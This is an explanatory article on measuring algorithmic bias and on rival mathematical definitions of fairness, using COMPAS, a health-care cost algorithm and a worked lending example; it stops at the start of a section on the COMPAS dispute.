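# Measuring and reducing algorithmic bias: rival definitions of fairness and the comparison with human bias

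## What does it mean to say that a decision system is biased?

Algorithmic bias is systematic skew in the output of computer systems, especially where it affects how institutions treat people. Banks use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, hospitals to decide who gets extra care, and courts to decide who waits for trial in jail. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language, now do some similar work, such as screening job applications. The worry is that the errors and benefits of these systems are spread unevenly across protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law or ethics forbids unjustified unequal treatment. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of an online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives a historical reason why race and gender get most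 of the attention. Whole societies have organized themselves around these traits, so the same people lost out in jobs, schooling, credit and housing at once.

Research on the subject grew quickly after a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts the dispute. The news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high risk far more often than white people. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both statements were true. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) think this is typical, because an algorithm's defenders usually mean that it is statistically unbiased while its opponents mean that it is morally biased, and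 both can be right.

### Three meanings of one word

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that writers use "bias" sometimes as a neutral description and sometimes as a criticism. Writers still do both. Birhane's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Algorithmic Bias*, defines the term as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes". This definition works for marking out a field, but it combines claims that need different evidence.

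Bias can mean systematic statistical error, where a model's estimates miss in a consistent direction. For example, a model might predict that 30% of a set of borrowers will default when 20% do. Anyone with the predictions and the outcomes can check for this. Bias can also mean unequal outcomes between groups, such as different approval rates or different rates of mistaken refusal, which can be found by counting outcomes in each group. A third meaning is wrongful discrimination, which counts alone can't establish because people have to argue about which reasons for treating people differently are good ones. Fazelpour and Danks cover all three meanings with one neutral definition, systematic deviation from some norm, and let the speaker specify the norm.

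Systematic error, unequal outcomes and wrongful discrimination can each occur without the others. A lender that trained its model on loans from a recession will overestimate everybody's risk if it still uses the model after the economy has recovered. If two groups have the same spread of true risk and the model adds the same excess to both, they get identical approval rates and nobody suffers for belonging to either group. An accurate model of heart disease will send many more 70-year-olds than 30-year-olds for tests, which is an unequal outcome that few people would call a wrong. An example of wrongful discrimination alone is more contrived. Suppose a bank has accurate scores, but one branch manager turns down every tenth creditworthy woman because she is a woman, and the manager of another, equally busy branch does the same to men. Approval rates across the bank are equal and the scores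 contain no error, but every applicant turned down for their sex has a grievance.

The hardest disputes concern accurate models of an unjust world. Black people in the United States have less wealth and lower incomes on average than white people, so a lender's model may give Black applicants worse scores on average even if it has no access to race and makes no statistical errors. The philosopher Deborah Hellman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, argues that if past discrimination produced the gap in wealth, a bank that acts on the scores compounds the injustice. She considers this a moral reason against acting on them, though one that other reasons can outweigh, and better measurement won't settle whether she is right.

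US law recognizes two forms of wrongful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification.

### From past cases to a decision

Developers build a predictive model from records of past cases. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual steps. The developer chooses the inputs, called features (for a loan, these might include income, debts and payment history), and the outcome to predict, called the label (whether the borrower defaulted). The developer sets aside part of the data for testing. A learning procedure uses the rest to adjust the model so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, according to a measure of error the developer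 chose. The developer then tests the model on the records set aside. For a new applicant, the finished model produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely the outcome is for that person.

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold above which the lender flags a person and, in this case, refuses the loan. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default loses it $4,000. Lending to someone whose probability of default is *p* then earns an average of 1,000(1 − *p*) − 4,000*p* dollars, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.2. So the lender should refuse anyone with a score above 20%. If a default cost only $1,000, the threshold would rise to 50%, even with the same model. This calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. In *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), the economist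 Sendhil Mullainathan makes the general point using bail. He describes the algorithm as supplying a curve that shows how much crime to expect for each number of people released, and says that choosing a point on that curve is a moral decision for society to make.

One measures a model's performance by comparing its flags with what happened. For example, a lender might look back at 200 borrowers whose loans have ended, knowing who defaulted and whom the model flagged at the start. Of the 100 borrowers in group A, 50 defaulted; the model flagged 50 people and was right about 40 of them. Of the 100 in group B, 20 defaulted; the model flagged 20 and was right about 16. In the table, "positive" means flagged, a usage from medical testing.

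| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged and defaulted (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but repaid (false positives) | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged but defaulted (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged and repaid (true negatives) | 40 | 76 |
| Base rate: share of the group who defaulted | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Share of the group whom the model flagged | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
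| False positive rate: among those who repaid, share flagged | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| False negative rate: among those who defaulted, share not flagged | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value: among those flagged, share who defaulted | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 80/100 = 80% | 92/100 = 92% |

The model treats groups A and B alike by some measures and differently by others. In each group, it flags as many people as default, so it does not overestimate either group's risk overall. In both groups, a flagged borrower has an 80% chance of default, and the model misses 20% of defaulters. But among borrowers who would have repaid, it flags 20% in group A and 5% in group B, a gap of 15 percentage points in favor of group B. If the lender refuses everyone flagged, it approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B. The table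 does not establish whether these differences are wrongful, which would depend partly on why the base rates differ.

The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who repaid. It is easy to divide by the number flagged instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition does. That gives 10/50 for group A and 4/20 for group B, or 20% for both, so the 15-point gap disappears.

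### Unrepresentative data and borrowed judgments

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two colleagues. One builds a smile detector and finds that it misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women until there are as many as of men, and the detector gets better at recognizing women's smiles. Her colleague is building a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, based on people's ratings of earlier candidates. He finds that it passes over women, so he collects many more women's records too, but the model does not improve.

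A system can be biased because its data are unrepresentative. A model makes poor predictions about kinds of people who seldom appear in its training data. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labeled pictures, took about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A system trained on it was worse at recognizing a bridegroom in photographs from India or Pakistan than in American or European ones. Sampling each group in proportion to its size may not solve this. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a proportional sample of 2,000 people contains 100 of them, which may be too few to learn from. Skewed test data can also hide the failure. In two common face benchmarks, darker-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images, and a system that got every one of them wrong in the second set could still score above 95%.

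Training data can mislead a system even when it includes equal numbers from each group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some researchers traced part of face-analysis systems' poor performance on women to training on celebrities. Famous women wear more makeup than other women, so the systems learned to treat makeup as a sign of being female. Lenders' data has a different gap, known as selective labels, because lenders learn whether applicants repay only if they accepted them.

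The colleague with the job candidates had a different problem, which more data could not have solved. His labels were past decisions, and a model trained on biased ratings learns to reproduce them. More ratings only make it reproduce them more exactly. Fazelpour and Danks note that biased perceptions alone can produce a gap in ratings between two people who perform equally well, and that later decisions can then turn that gap into a real difference.

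Arrest records are the most disputed labels of this kind. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record whom the police arrested, which depends both on behavior and on where officers patrol. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that under these conditions extra information can make a model worse. For example, two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily patrolled neighborhood. If neighborhood has little to do with offending, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offenses to build up the same record there. A model that includes neighborhood will correctly predict more future arrests for this person. If that prediction is used to estimate future crime, it will rank this person as the higher risk of the two, when they are probably the lower.

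Their rule is to leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true one, or the reverse. The rule is mathematically sound but hard to apply, because nobody observes true offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate true offending for the 25,918 felony arrests in their data, and whether dropping neighborhood helped depended on their assumptions about how neighborhood relates to crime.

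### A badly chosen target

Sometimes the records are accurate and complete, but the developer chose the wrong thing for the model to predict. The best-documented case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. Outsiders can rarely inspect these products, but the researchers had this one's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict, and the patients' later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

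The hospital automatically identified for the program anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, though the two groups should have been about equally sick if the scores tracked need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3% more than the white patients' 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anemia. The scores favored white patients, who could get into the program while less ill.

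The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and it did that well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so judged on cost, there was hardly any bias. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest some likely reasons. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to care even when they are insured, and distrust of doctors or discrimination by them may keep Black patients from treatment. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will understate the needs of people on whom the system spends less for the same level of illness.

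To gauge how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients automatically identified for the program who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the number of places was fixed, about two and a half times as many Black patients were identified.

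Hospitals could not use the simulation's method to reach 46.5%, though, because it relied on illness that became known only after the scoring. For a fairer test of what is achievable, the team trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores under the model that predicted total cost, 21.0% under the model that predicted avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% under the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The illness model was worse at predicting spending, with its top group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% under the cost model, but that seems a small loss for a program meant to find sick people.

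Doctors had the final say on enrollment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, whereas random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found the same result. Its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

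Nobody seems to have intended this bias. Cost was the industry's standard target, it was easy to get from insurance claims, and sick people generally cost more. Mullainathan, one of the study's four authors, called the use of cost a subtle engineering choice in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). The question "is the algorithm biased?" is incomplete unless it specifies what the scores are meant to estimate, because the same scores were close to unbiased as estimates of cost but badly biased as estimates of need.

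A developer who has to use a poor target may still get better results by leaving out some inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic version of the patient data that Obermeyer's team released to train two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Because the data are synthetic, the size of the gain is uncertain, but its direction matches their theory. A small sample may be enough to detect a poor target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing candidate targets on 1,024 of these patients, 3% of the data, and reported that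 the method could identify the least biased target.

### Proxies

People often propose to prevent bias by deleting race or sex from the inputs, but the health-care algorithm was biased even though it had no access to race. Such deletions fail partly because other inputs carry much of the same information. An input that is permitted in itself but informative about a protected trait is called a proxy. ZIP codes are the standard example. Because American housing is segregated, a borrower's ZIP code reveals a good deal about the borrower's race. A lender's model that learns to give lower scores to applicants from certain ZIP codes may therefore refuse nearly the same people as a model that used race openly. Deleting race guards against the most direct form of disparate treatment but leaves disparate impact unchanged.

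A ban on using a protected trait could extend to its proxies, but philosophers disagree about what counts as a proxy. On a simple view, any input that correlates strongly enough with the trait is one. This definition requires a threshold and a direction for the correlation, since almost every graduate of a women's college is a woman, but most women did not attend one. On a narrower view, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome purely because it correlates with the trait. Attendance at a women's college might count if a model for hiring programmers marked down graduates of those colleges. ZIP code would not count, because it also reflects income, even though it is the standard example of a proxy. On a third view, history matters, and ZIP code is a proxy because housing discrimination helped create its correlation with race. A lender ordered to remove all proxies would keep ZIP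 codes on the second view and drop them on the third. On the first, it might also have to drop income, and would have few useful inputs left.

Leaving a trait such as ethnicity or sex out of a model can also do harm. HbA1c, the blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, differs in complicated ways by ethnicity and sex. Suresh and Guttag warn that a single model may therefore suit no group particularly well, even when the data include plenty of patients from each.

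### Use in a setting the model was not built for

A sound model can become biased when people use it in a setting or for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a large public university in China that predicts student success with a model built from the records of a small private college in the United States. Different things cause students to succeed at the two schools, so the predictions may be less accurate for some students than for others. The purpose can change too. Developers designed criminal risk tools to estimate the chance of a future offense, but some courts have used them to help set the length of sentences. *ECHO* (2025) describes a further change, in which a system meant to assist a person ends up deciding alone, and nobody weighs its score against other evidence.

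How people use a flag can even reverse whom an error hurts. In the lending example, group A's higher false positive rate means that more of its reliable borrowers miss out on a loan. If the lender instead used the same flags to offer free debt counseling, those borrowers would get help they did not need, and few people in group A would object.

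## How can fairness be defined mathematically?

Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness. Most compare groups. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reduces these group definitions to variations on three conditions. Others compare individuals, or compare a person with an imagined version of the same person in a different group.

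The group definitions can be written with four symbols. In the lending example, *G* is the borrower's group, A or B. *Y* is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if they repay. *F* is 1 if the model flags the borrower, which would lead the lender to refuse the loan, and 0 otherwise. *S* is the risk score. A vertical bar means "given that", so P(*F* = 1 | *G* = A) is the probability that the model flags a borrower in group A.

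### Equal rates of refusal

People who complain that a lender turns away too many of one group's applicants want demographic parity, which means that the model flags each group at the same rate:

P(*F* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*F* = 1 | *G* = B)

The lending model fails this test. It flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points in favor of group B. Because the formula does not contain *Y*, a lender can apply the test to all applicants, including those it refused, whose repayment it will never observe.

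Ignoring repayment has drawbacks too. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out that a lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still pass if it flagged the same percentage of each. A perfect model would fail because it would flag only the people who default, 50 in group A and 20 in group B. To match group A's 50%, the lender would have to refuse at least 30 people in group B who would have repaid.

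Some people accept that a lender may consider income, say, but object if it treats two groups differently at the same income. They want a conditional form of demographic parity, which Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, illustrate with defendants who have the same number of prior convictions. If *L* stands for the factors that count as legitimate, then for every value *l* of those factors:

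P(*F* = 1 | *L* = *l*, *G* = A) = P(*F* = 1 | *L* = *l*, *G* = B)

The lending table does not include incomes, so suppose that 80 people in group A and 20 in group B have low incomes, and that in both groups the model flags 60% of low-income borrowers and 10% of the rest. The model then flags 48 + 2 = 50 people in group A and 12 + 8 = 20 in group B, as in the table. It passes the conditional test even though the 30-point gap remains.

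The result therefore depends on what goes into *L*. *Classification* warns against including anything that is itself used to discriminate. For example, an employer who wanted to exclude a group could require a degree that the job doesn't need and few of the group's members have, and then show that it treats equally educated applicants alike.

### Equal error rates

ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was that its false positives fell more heavily on Black defendants. Hardt and colleagues proposed a definition that rules this out, equalized odds. It requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group:

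P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 0 and for *y* = 1

The lending model passes half of this test. It misses 20% of defaulters in each group, but it flags 20% of the people who repay in group A and 5% in group B. A perfect model would pass because it would make no errors.

Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only the people who merit the good outcome. For loans, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The lending model does not meet this standard, because it would approve 80% of such people in group A and 95% in group B.

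The formula for equal opportunity depends on which outcome is labelled positive. Hardt and colleagues let *Y* = 1 stand for repaying, so in their paper equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. In the lending table, "positive" means flagged as a likely defaulter, so the same requirement means equal false positive rates. Anyone who copied their formula without switching the labels would compare the share of defaulters the model catches in each group, find 80% in both, and wrongly conclude that the model passes.

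### Equal meaning for a flag or a score

COMPAS's defenders argued that its scores meant the same thing for everyone. For flags, the matching definition is predictive parity, which requires that flagged people be equally likely to have the outcome in each group:

P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G* = B)

The lending model passes because 80% of flagged borrowers default in both groups. But *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) notes that some authors use the name for a stricter test, under which unflagged borrowers in both groups must also be equally likely to repay. The model fails this stricter test because 40 out of 50 unflagged borrowers repaid in group A (80%), compared with 76 out of 80 in group B (95%).

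Calibration applies the same idea to scores. Among people with a score of *s*, a share *s* has the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*

Some authors drop the final "= *s*" and require only that a score mean the same thing in each group. Garg and colleagues explain that the difference is small because one can relabel the scores. If a score of 7 out of 10 goes with a 30% chance of default in both groups, the lender can replace 7 with 30%.

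Calibration applies to scores, so suppose the lending model gave 80% to everyone it flagged, 20% to everyone else in group A, and 5% to everyone else in group B. These scores are calibrated because the share of people who defaulted at each score matches that score. If the lender then lowered its threshold to 10%, it would flag all of group A, of whom 50% defaulted, and the same 20 people as before in group B, of whom 80% defaulted. Predictive parity would fail even though the scores were still calibrated, so calibration does not guarantee that flagged people default at the same rate in each group.

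Error rates have a counterpart for scores, which *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, calls balance. It requires that people who repay have the same average score in each group, and likewise for people who default. The scores above fail both requirements. People who repay average 32% in group A and about 9% in group B, while defaulters average 68% and 65%.

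### Independence, separation and sufficiency

The three conditions in *Classification* limit what can be predicted from a person's group. Independence (*S* ⊥ *G*) means that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their score. Separation (*S* ⊥ *G* | *Y*) means that it doesn't help predict their score once you know whether they defaulted. Sufficiency (*Y* ⊥ *G* | *S*) means that it doesn't help predict whether they will default once you know their score. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". For a model that only issues flags, *F* replaces *S*.

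| Definition | Other names in use | Condition | Lending example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Statistical parity, group fairness | Independence | Fails |
| Conditional demographic parity | Conditional statistical parity | Weaker form of independence | Depends on the factors chosen |
| Equalized odds | Error rate balance | Separation | Fails |
| Equal opportunity, for loans | Predictive equality | Weaker form of separation | Fails |
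| Predictive parity | None common | Weaker form of sufficiency | Passes |
| Calibration | Calibration within groups, well-calibration | Sufficiency | Passes with the scores above |

Predictive parity is weaker than sufficiency, which also covers people without a flag, so the lending model's flags do not fully satisfy any of the three conditions. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect set of flags can satisfy even two of them, as the next section explains.

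Models often satisfy sufficiency even when developers don't aim for it. *Classification* describes a model that was trained, without any fairness constraint, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both men and women. This tends to happen when a model's inputs predict which group people belong to. A rule that required only sufficiency would therefore change little about how developers now build models.

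Researchers who studied educational tests had variants of all three conditions by 1971, before machine learning researchers took them up. One of them, Robert Thorndike, proposed that the share of each group a test selects should match the share that succeeds. The lending model meets a similar standard because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, the same shares that default.

Checking any of the group definitions requires only records of people's groups, scores, outcomes and, for the conditional form, a few other facts. This makes the definitions practical, but it also means they can't show how a gap arose. Two lenders could produce identical tables, one because its staff disliked group A and the other because group A had lower incomes. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for any test that uses only groups, predictions and outcomes.

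### Fairness through unawareness

Someone who suspects that a bank refused them a loan because of their race may want a guarantee that its model does not use race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness through unawareness as not explicitly using any protected trait in the decision. In symbols, *F* = *f*(*X*), where the inputs *X* do not include *G*. We can't tell from the lending table whether the model meets this definition, because the table does not list the model's inputs.

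Deleting a trait from a model's inputs is not enough, because other inputs can act as proxies for it, including some less obvious than a ZIP code. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One such clue reveals very little, but a whole browsing history contains many. Suppose two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many unrelated, normally distributed inputs. The best guess at a person's group is then right 54% of the time from one input, 84% from 100 inputs and 98% from 400. If group membership helps to predict the outcome, a model trained on all these inputs will in effect reconstruct it, so deleting the trait itself will hardly change the model's scores.

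Deleting the protected attribute can also hurt the people it was meant to protect. *Fairness by Gender*, an online analysis of the COMPAS data, found that women were substantially less likely than men with the same score to face a new criminal charge, and that women's scores ran one to two points higher than those of men with the same actual risk. The University of Toronto lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* use this finding to explain what goes wrong when a score ignores sex. Suppose that among people with a certain criminal record, half of them women, 40% of the women and 60% of the men reoffend. A model without data on sex will give everyone a 50% risk, which is too high for the women and too low for the men. It satisfies unawareness but is not calibrated for either sex, and a judge who relied on it could jail women while releasing men who were more dangerous.

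### Individual fairness

Equal group totals can hide unfairness to individuals. The two branch managers described earlier, one biased against women and the other against men, gave the bank equal overall approval rates for both sexes. But at the first branch, a creditworthy woman had a 10% chance of being refused because of her sex, while an equally creditworthy man had no such risk. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes a definition that rules this out by requiring that similar people should get similar treatment.

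They start with a measure of similarity. For any two people *x* and *y*, the distance *d*(*x*, *y*) is small if the two are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. The model *M* gives each person a probability of each decision, so some decisions may involve a lottery. Fairness then requires, for every pair of people:

*D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *D* measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are. If the only decisions are to lend or refuse, *D* can be the difference between their chances of refusal. The rule, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition, prevents a small difference between people from producing a big difference in treatment. If two applicants are at distance 0.2, their chances of refusal can differ by at most 20 percentage points. Equally creditworthy applicants are at distance zero and must have the same chance of refusal, so the branch managers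 break the rule.

This condition is strict enough to rule out many ordinary thresholds as well. Suppose *d* is ten times the difference in default risk, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with risks of 19% and 21% are then at distance 0.2, but a lender with a 20% threshold always accepts the first and always refuses the second. To comply, the lender could raise the chance of refusal steadily from zero at a risk of 15% to certainty at 25%.

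A lender can always comply by treating everyone identically. Dwork and colleagues let the lender choose the complying rule that minimizes its losses, which a computer can find efficiently. Individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if the two groups, taken as a whole, are close together according to *d*. If *d* tracks default risk, groups A and B are not close. The lending table doesn't show how similar any two borrowers are, so we can't use it to determine whether the model is individually fair.

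The main objection is that somebody has to choose *d*. Imagine two applicants, one with a 15% risk of default and the other with a 25% risk, where the difference exists only because employers discriminated against the second and lowered her income. A lender would call them dissimilar, while a civil rights group might call them equally deserving. The formula can't settle this disagreement, because it takes *d* as an input. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that obtaining the measure was among the hardest parts of their approach. They hoped a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a later proposal by Ilvento that relies on a human arbiter. That may be more practical than writing down a formula, but people would still disagree about who should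 be the arbiter.

### Counterfactual fairness

Another way to put the complaint is "I would have got the loan if I had been white". Kusner and colleagues turned this into a definition, counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write *F*[*G* ← B] for the flag the model would have produced if the person had belonged to group B. For members of group A with inputs *x*, the requirement is:

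P(*F*[*G* ← A] = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = P(*F*[*G* ← B] = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = A)

The same must hold for members of group B with the groups swapped. Nobody can observe the imagined case, so it has to be calculated from a causal model, which is a diagram of what causes what, with an equation for each effect.

Kusner and colleagues use car insurance as an example. In their diagram, arrows run from race and from aggressive driving to driving a red car, because in this invented world people of a certain race and aggressive drivers both prefer red. A third arrow runs from aggressive driving to accidents. No path of arrows leads from race to accidents. The insurer knows who drives a red car but not who drives aggressively.

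In a made-up example, a driver's taste for red equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to the race in question. A driver of that race has a taste of 5, so her aggression, the hidden cause, is 3. If we change her race in the model and keep her aggression the same, her taste for red drops to 3. An insurer that sets prices by taste for red would then charge her less, so its prices are unfair even though it never uses race. An insurer that uses both race and taste can subtract the 2 and charge for aggression alone, which gives her the same price whatever her race. In this case the insurer needs to know race to be fair, whereas unawareness requires it to ignore race.

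The simplest way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only inputs that the protected trait does not affect, directly or indirectly, but this can rule out many inputs. If race affects wealth and wealth affects default, a lender can't use wealth or any other input that race has influenced. Counterfactual fairness is also close to demographic parity. If the hidden causes have the same distribution in both groups, a counterfactually fair model must flag both groups at the same rate. Under that assumption, the lending model is not counterfactually fair, because its rates are 50% and 20%. One critique of the definition is titled *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022).

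One can relax the definition by allowing some causal paths. In the Toronto notes, a student's age affects their choice of major, which affects the math they take and so their physics grade. Many people would not consider a gap that arises this way unfair, because the students chose their majors. But somebody has to decide which paths are fair, and according to the notes, nobody knows the true causal diagram.

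A deeper objection concerns what it means to change a person's race while holding the rest fixed. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) argues that one must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes them close to the actual world. For a Black applicant who grew up in a segregated neighborhood, changing only the box she ticks on a form leaves out most of the ways race has affected her finances. If we also change her parents' wealth, her school and her neighborhood, it is doubtful that we are still describing the same person. I don't think data alone can settle which comparison is right.

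### Fairness across overlapping subgroups

A model can treat each group fairly and still be unfair to people who belong to a particular combination of groups. The following example is adapted from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017). Suppose a lender has 100 applicants each from Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It refuses all the Black men and all the white women, and approves everyone else. Its refusal rate is 50% for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women, so it satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex separately.

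Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common techniques for making models fair often satisfy the constraint for each trait separately but leave substantial gaps between combinations of traits.

Checking every combination of traits is difficult because the number of combinations grows fast. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million, most of which will contain few people or none. Equal treatment for every conceivable set of people is also impossible, because the people a model wrongly flagged are themselves a set, with a false positive rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore require equal treatment only for subgroups that a reasonably simple rule about protected traits can pick out. Even then, no known fast method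 is guaranteed to find the worst-treated subgroup, though ordinary learning algorithms often do well at it. On a dataset about crime in American communities, the team trained models with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups defined by 18 protected traits.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, did something similar for calibration. They worried that calibration is too weak a requirement when it covers only a few large groups. Suppose a lender gives everyone in group A a default risk score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 20%. If those are the groups' actual default rates, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But if the lender refuses anyone with a score above 20%, it will turn down all of group A, including the half who would have repaid, and lend to all of group B.

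Their alternative, multicalibration, requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection, and the subgroups may overlap. For every subgroup *C* in the collection and every score *s*, with a small tolerance α:

|P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, person in *C*) − *s*| ≤ α

The collection might contain every subgroup that a combination of four attributes can define, and the attributes need not be protected traits. Suppose payment history identifies the 50 people in group A whom the original lending model did not flag. Ten of them defaulted, so a multicalibrated model would have to score them at about 20% and could no longer score them at 50% along with the rest of group A.

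To achieve multicalibration, an algorithm searches for a subgroup whose scores are off, shifts those scores by the size of the error, and repeats until it finds no more. Each shift makes the model more accurate. If a subgroup's scores are off by Δ, correcting them lowers the average squared error in that subgroup by Δ², which for the 50 people above is 0.3², or 0.09. The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop if the tolerance is fixed and the subgroups are not too small. This is why Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can say that multicalibration sacrifices essentially no accuracy, unlike many other definitions of fairness.

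Multicalibration is not designed to remove bias already present in the data. A model of medical costs could be multicalibrated and still understate how ill Black patients are, as the health-care algorithm did. Multicalibration also does not make error rates or approval rates equal across groups.

In practice the guarantee also covers fewer people than the theory suggests. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that it applies only to subgroups listed in advance or flagged by the search, and that tests of one leading method used at most three attributes, or roughly 14 to 28 combinations. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that a common error measure weights each subgroup by its size, so a small subgroup can have badly wrong scores and barely affect the total. Its experiments therefore also report the error of the worst subgroup after adjusting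 for size. Companies have made little use of multicalibration so far. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, attributes this partly to the need to specify subgroups by hand, which practitioners find hard, and to methods that do not scale or that can make a model worse by other measures. It proposes a new algorithm meant to avoid these problems.

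## Why can the definitions not all be satisfied at once?

In the lending example, a flag means the same thing in both groups, but the model wrongly flags more of group A's reliable borrowers. When base rates differ, even a better model generally can't remove that disparity and still have a flag mean the same thing in both groups. Researchers studying educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s, but the modern proofs came out of the argument over COMPAS.

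### The COMPAS dispute

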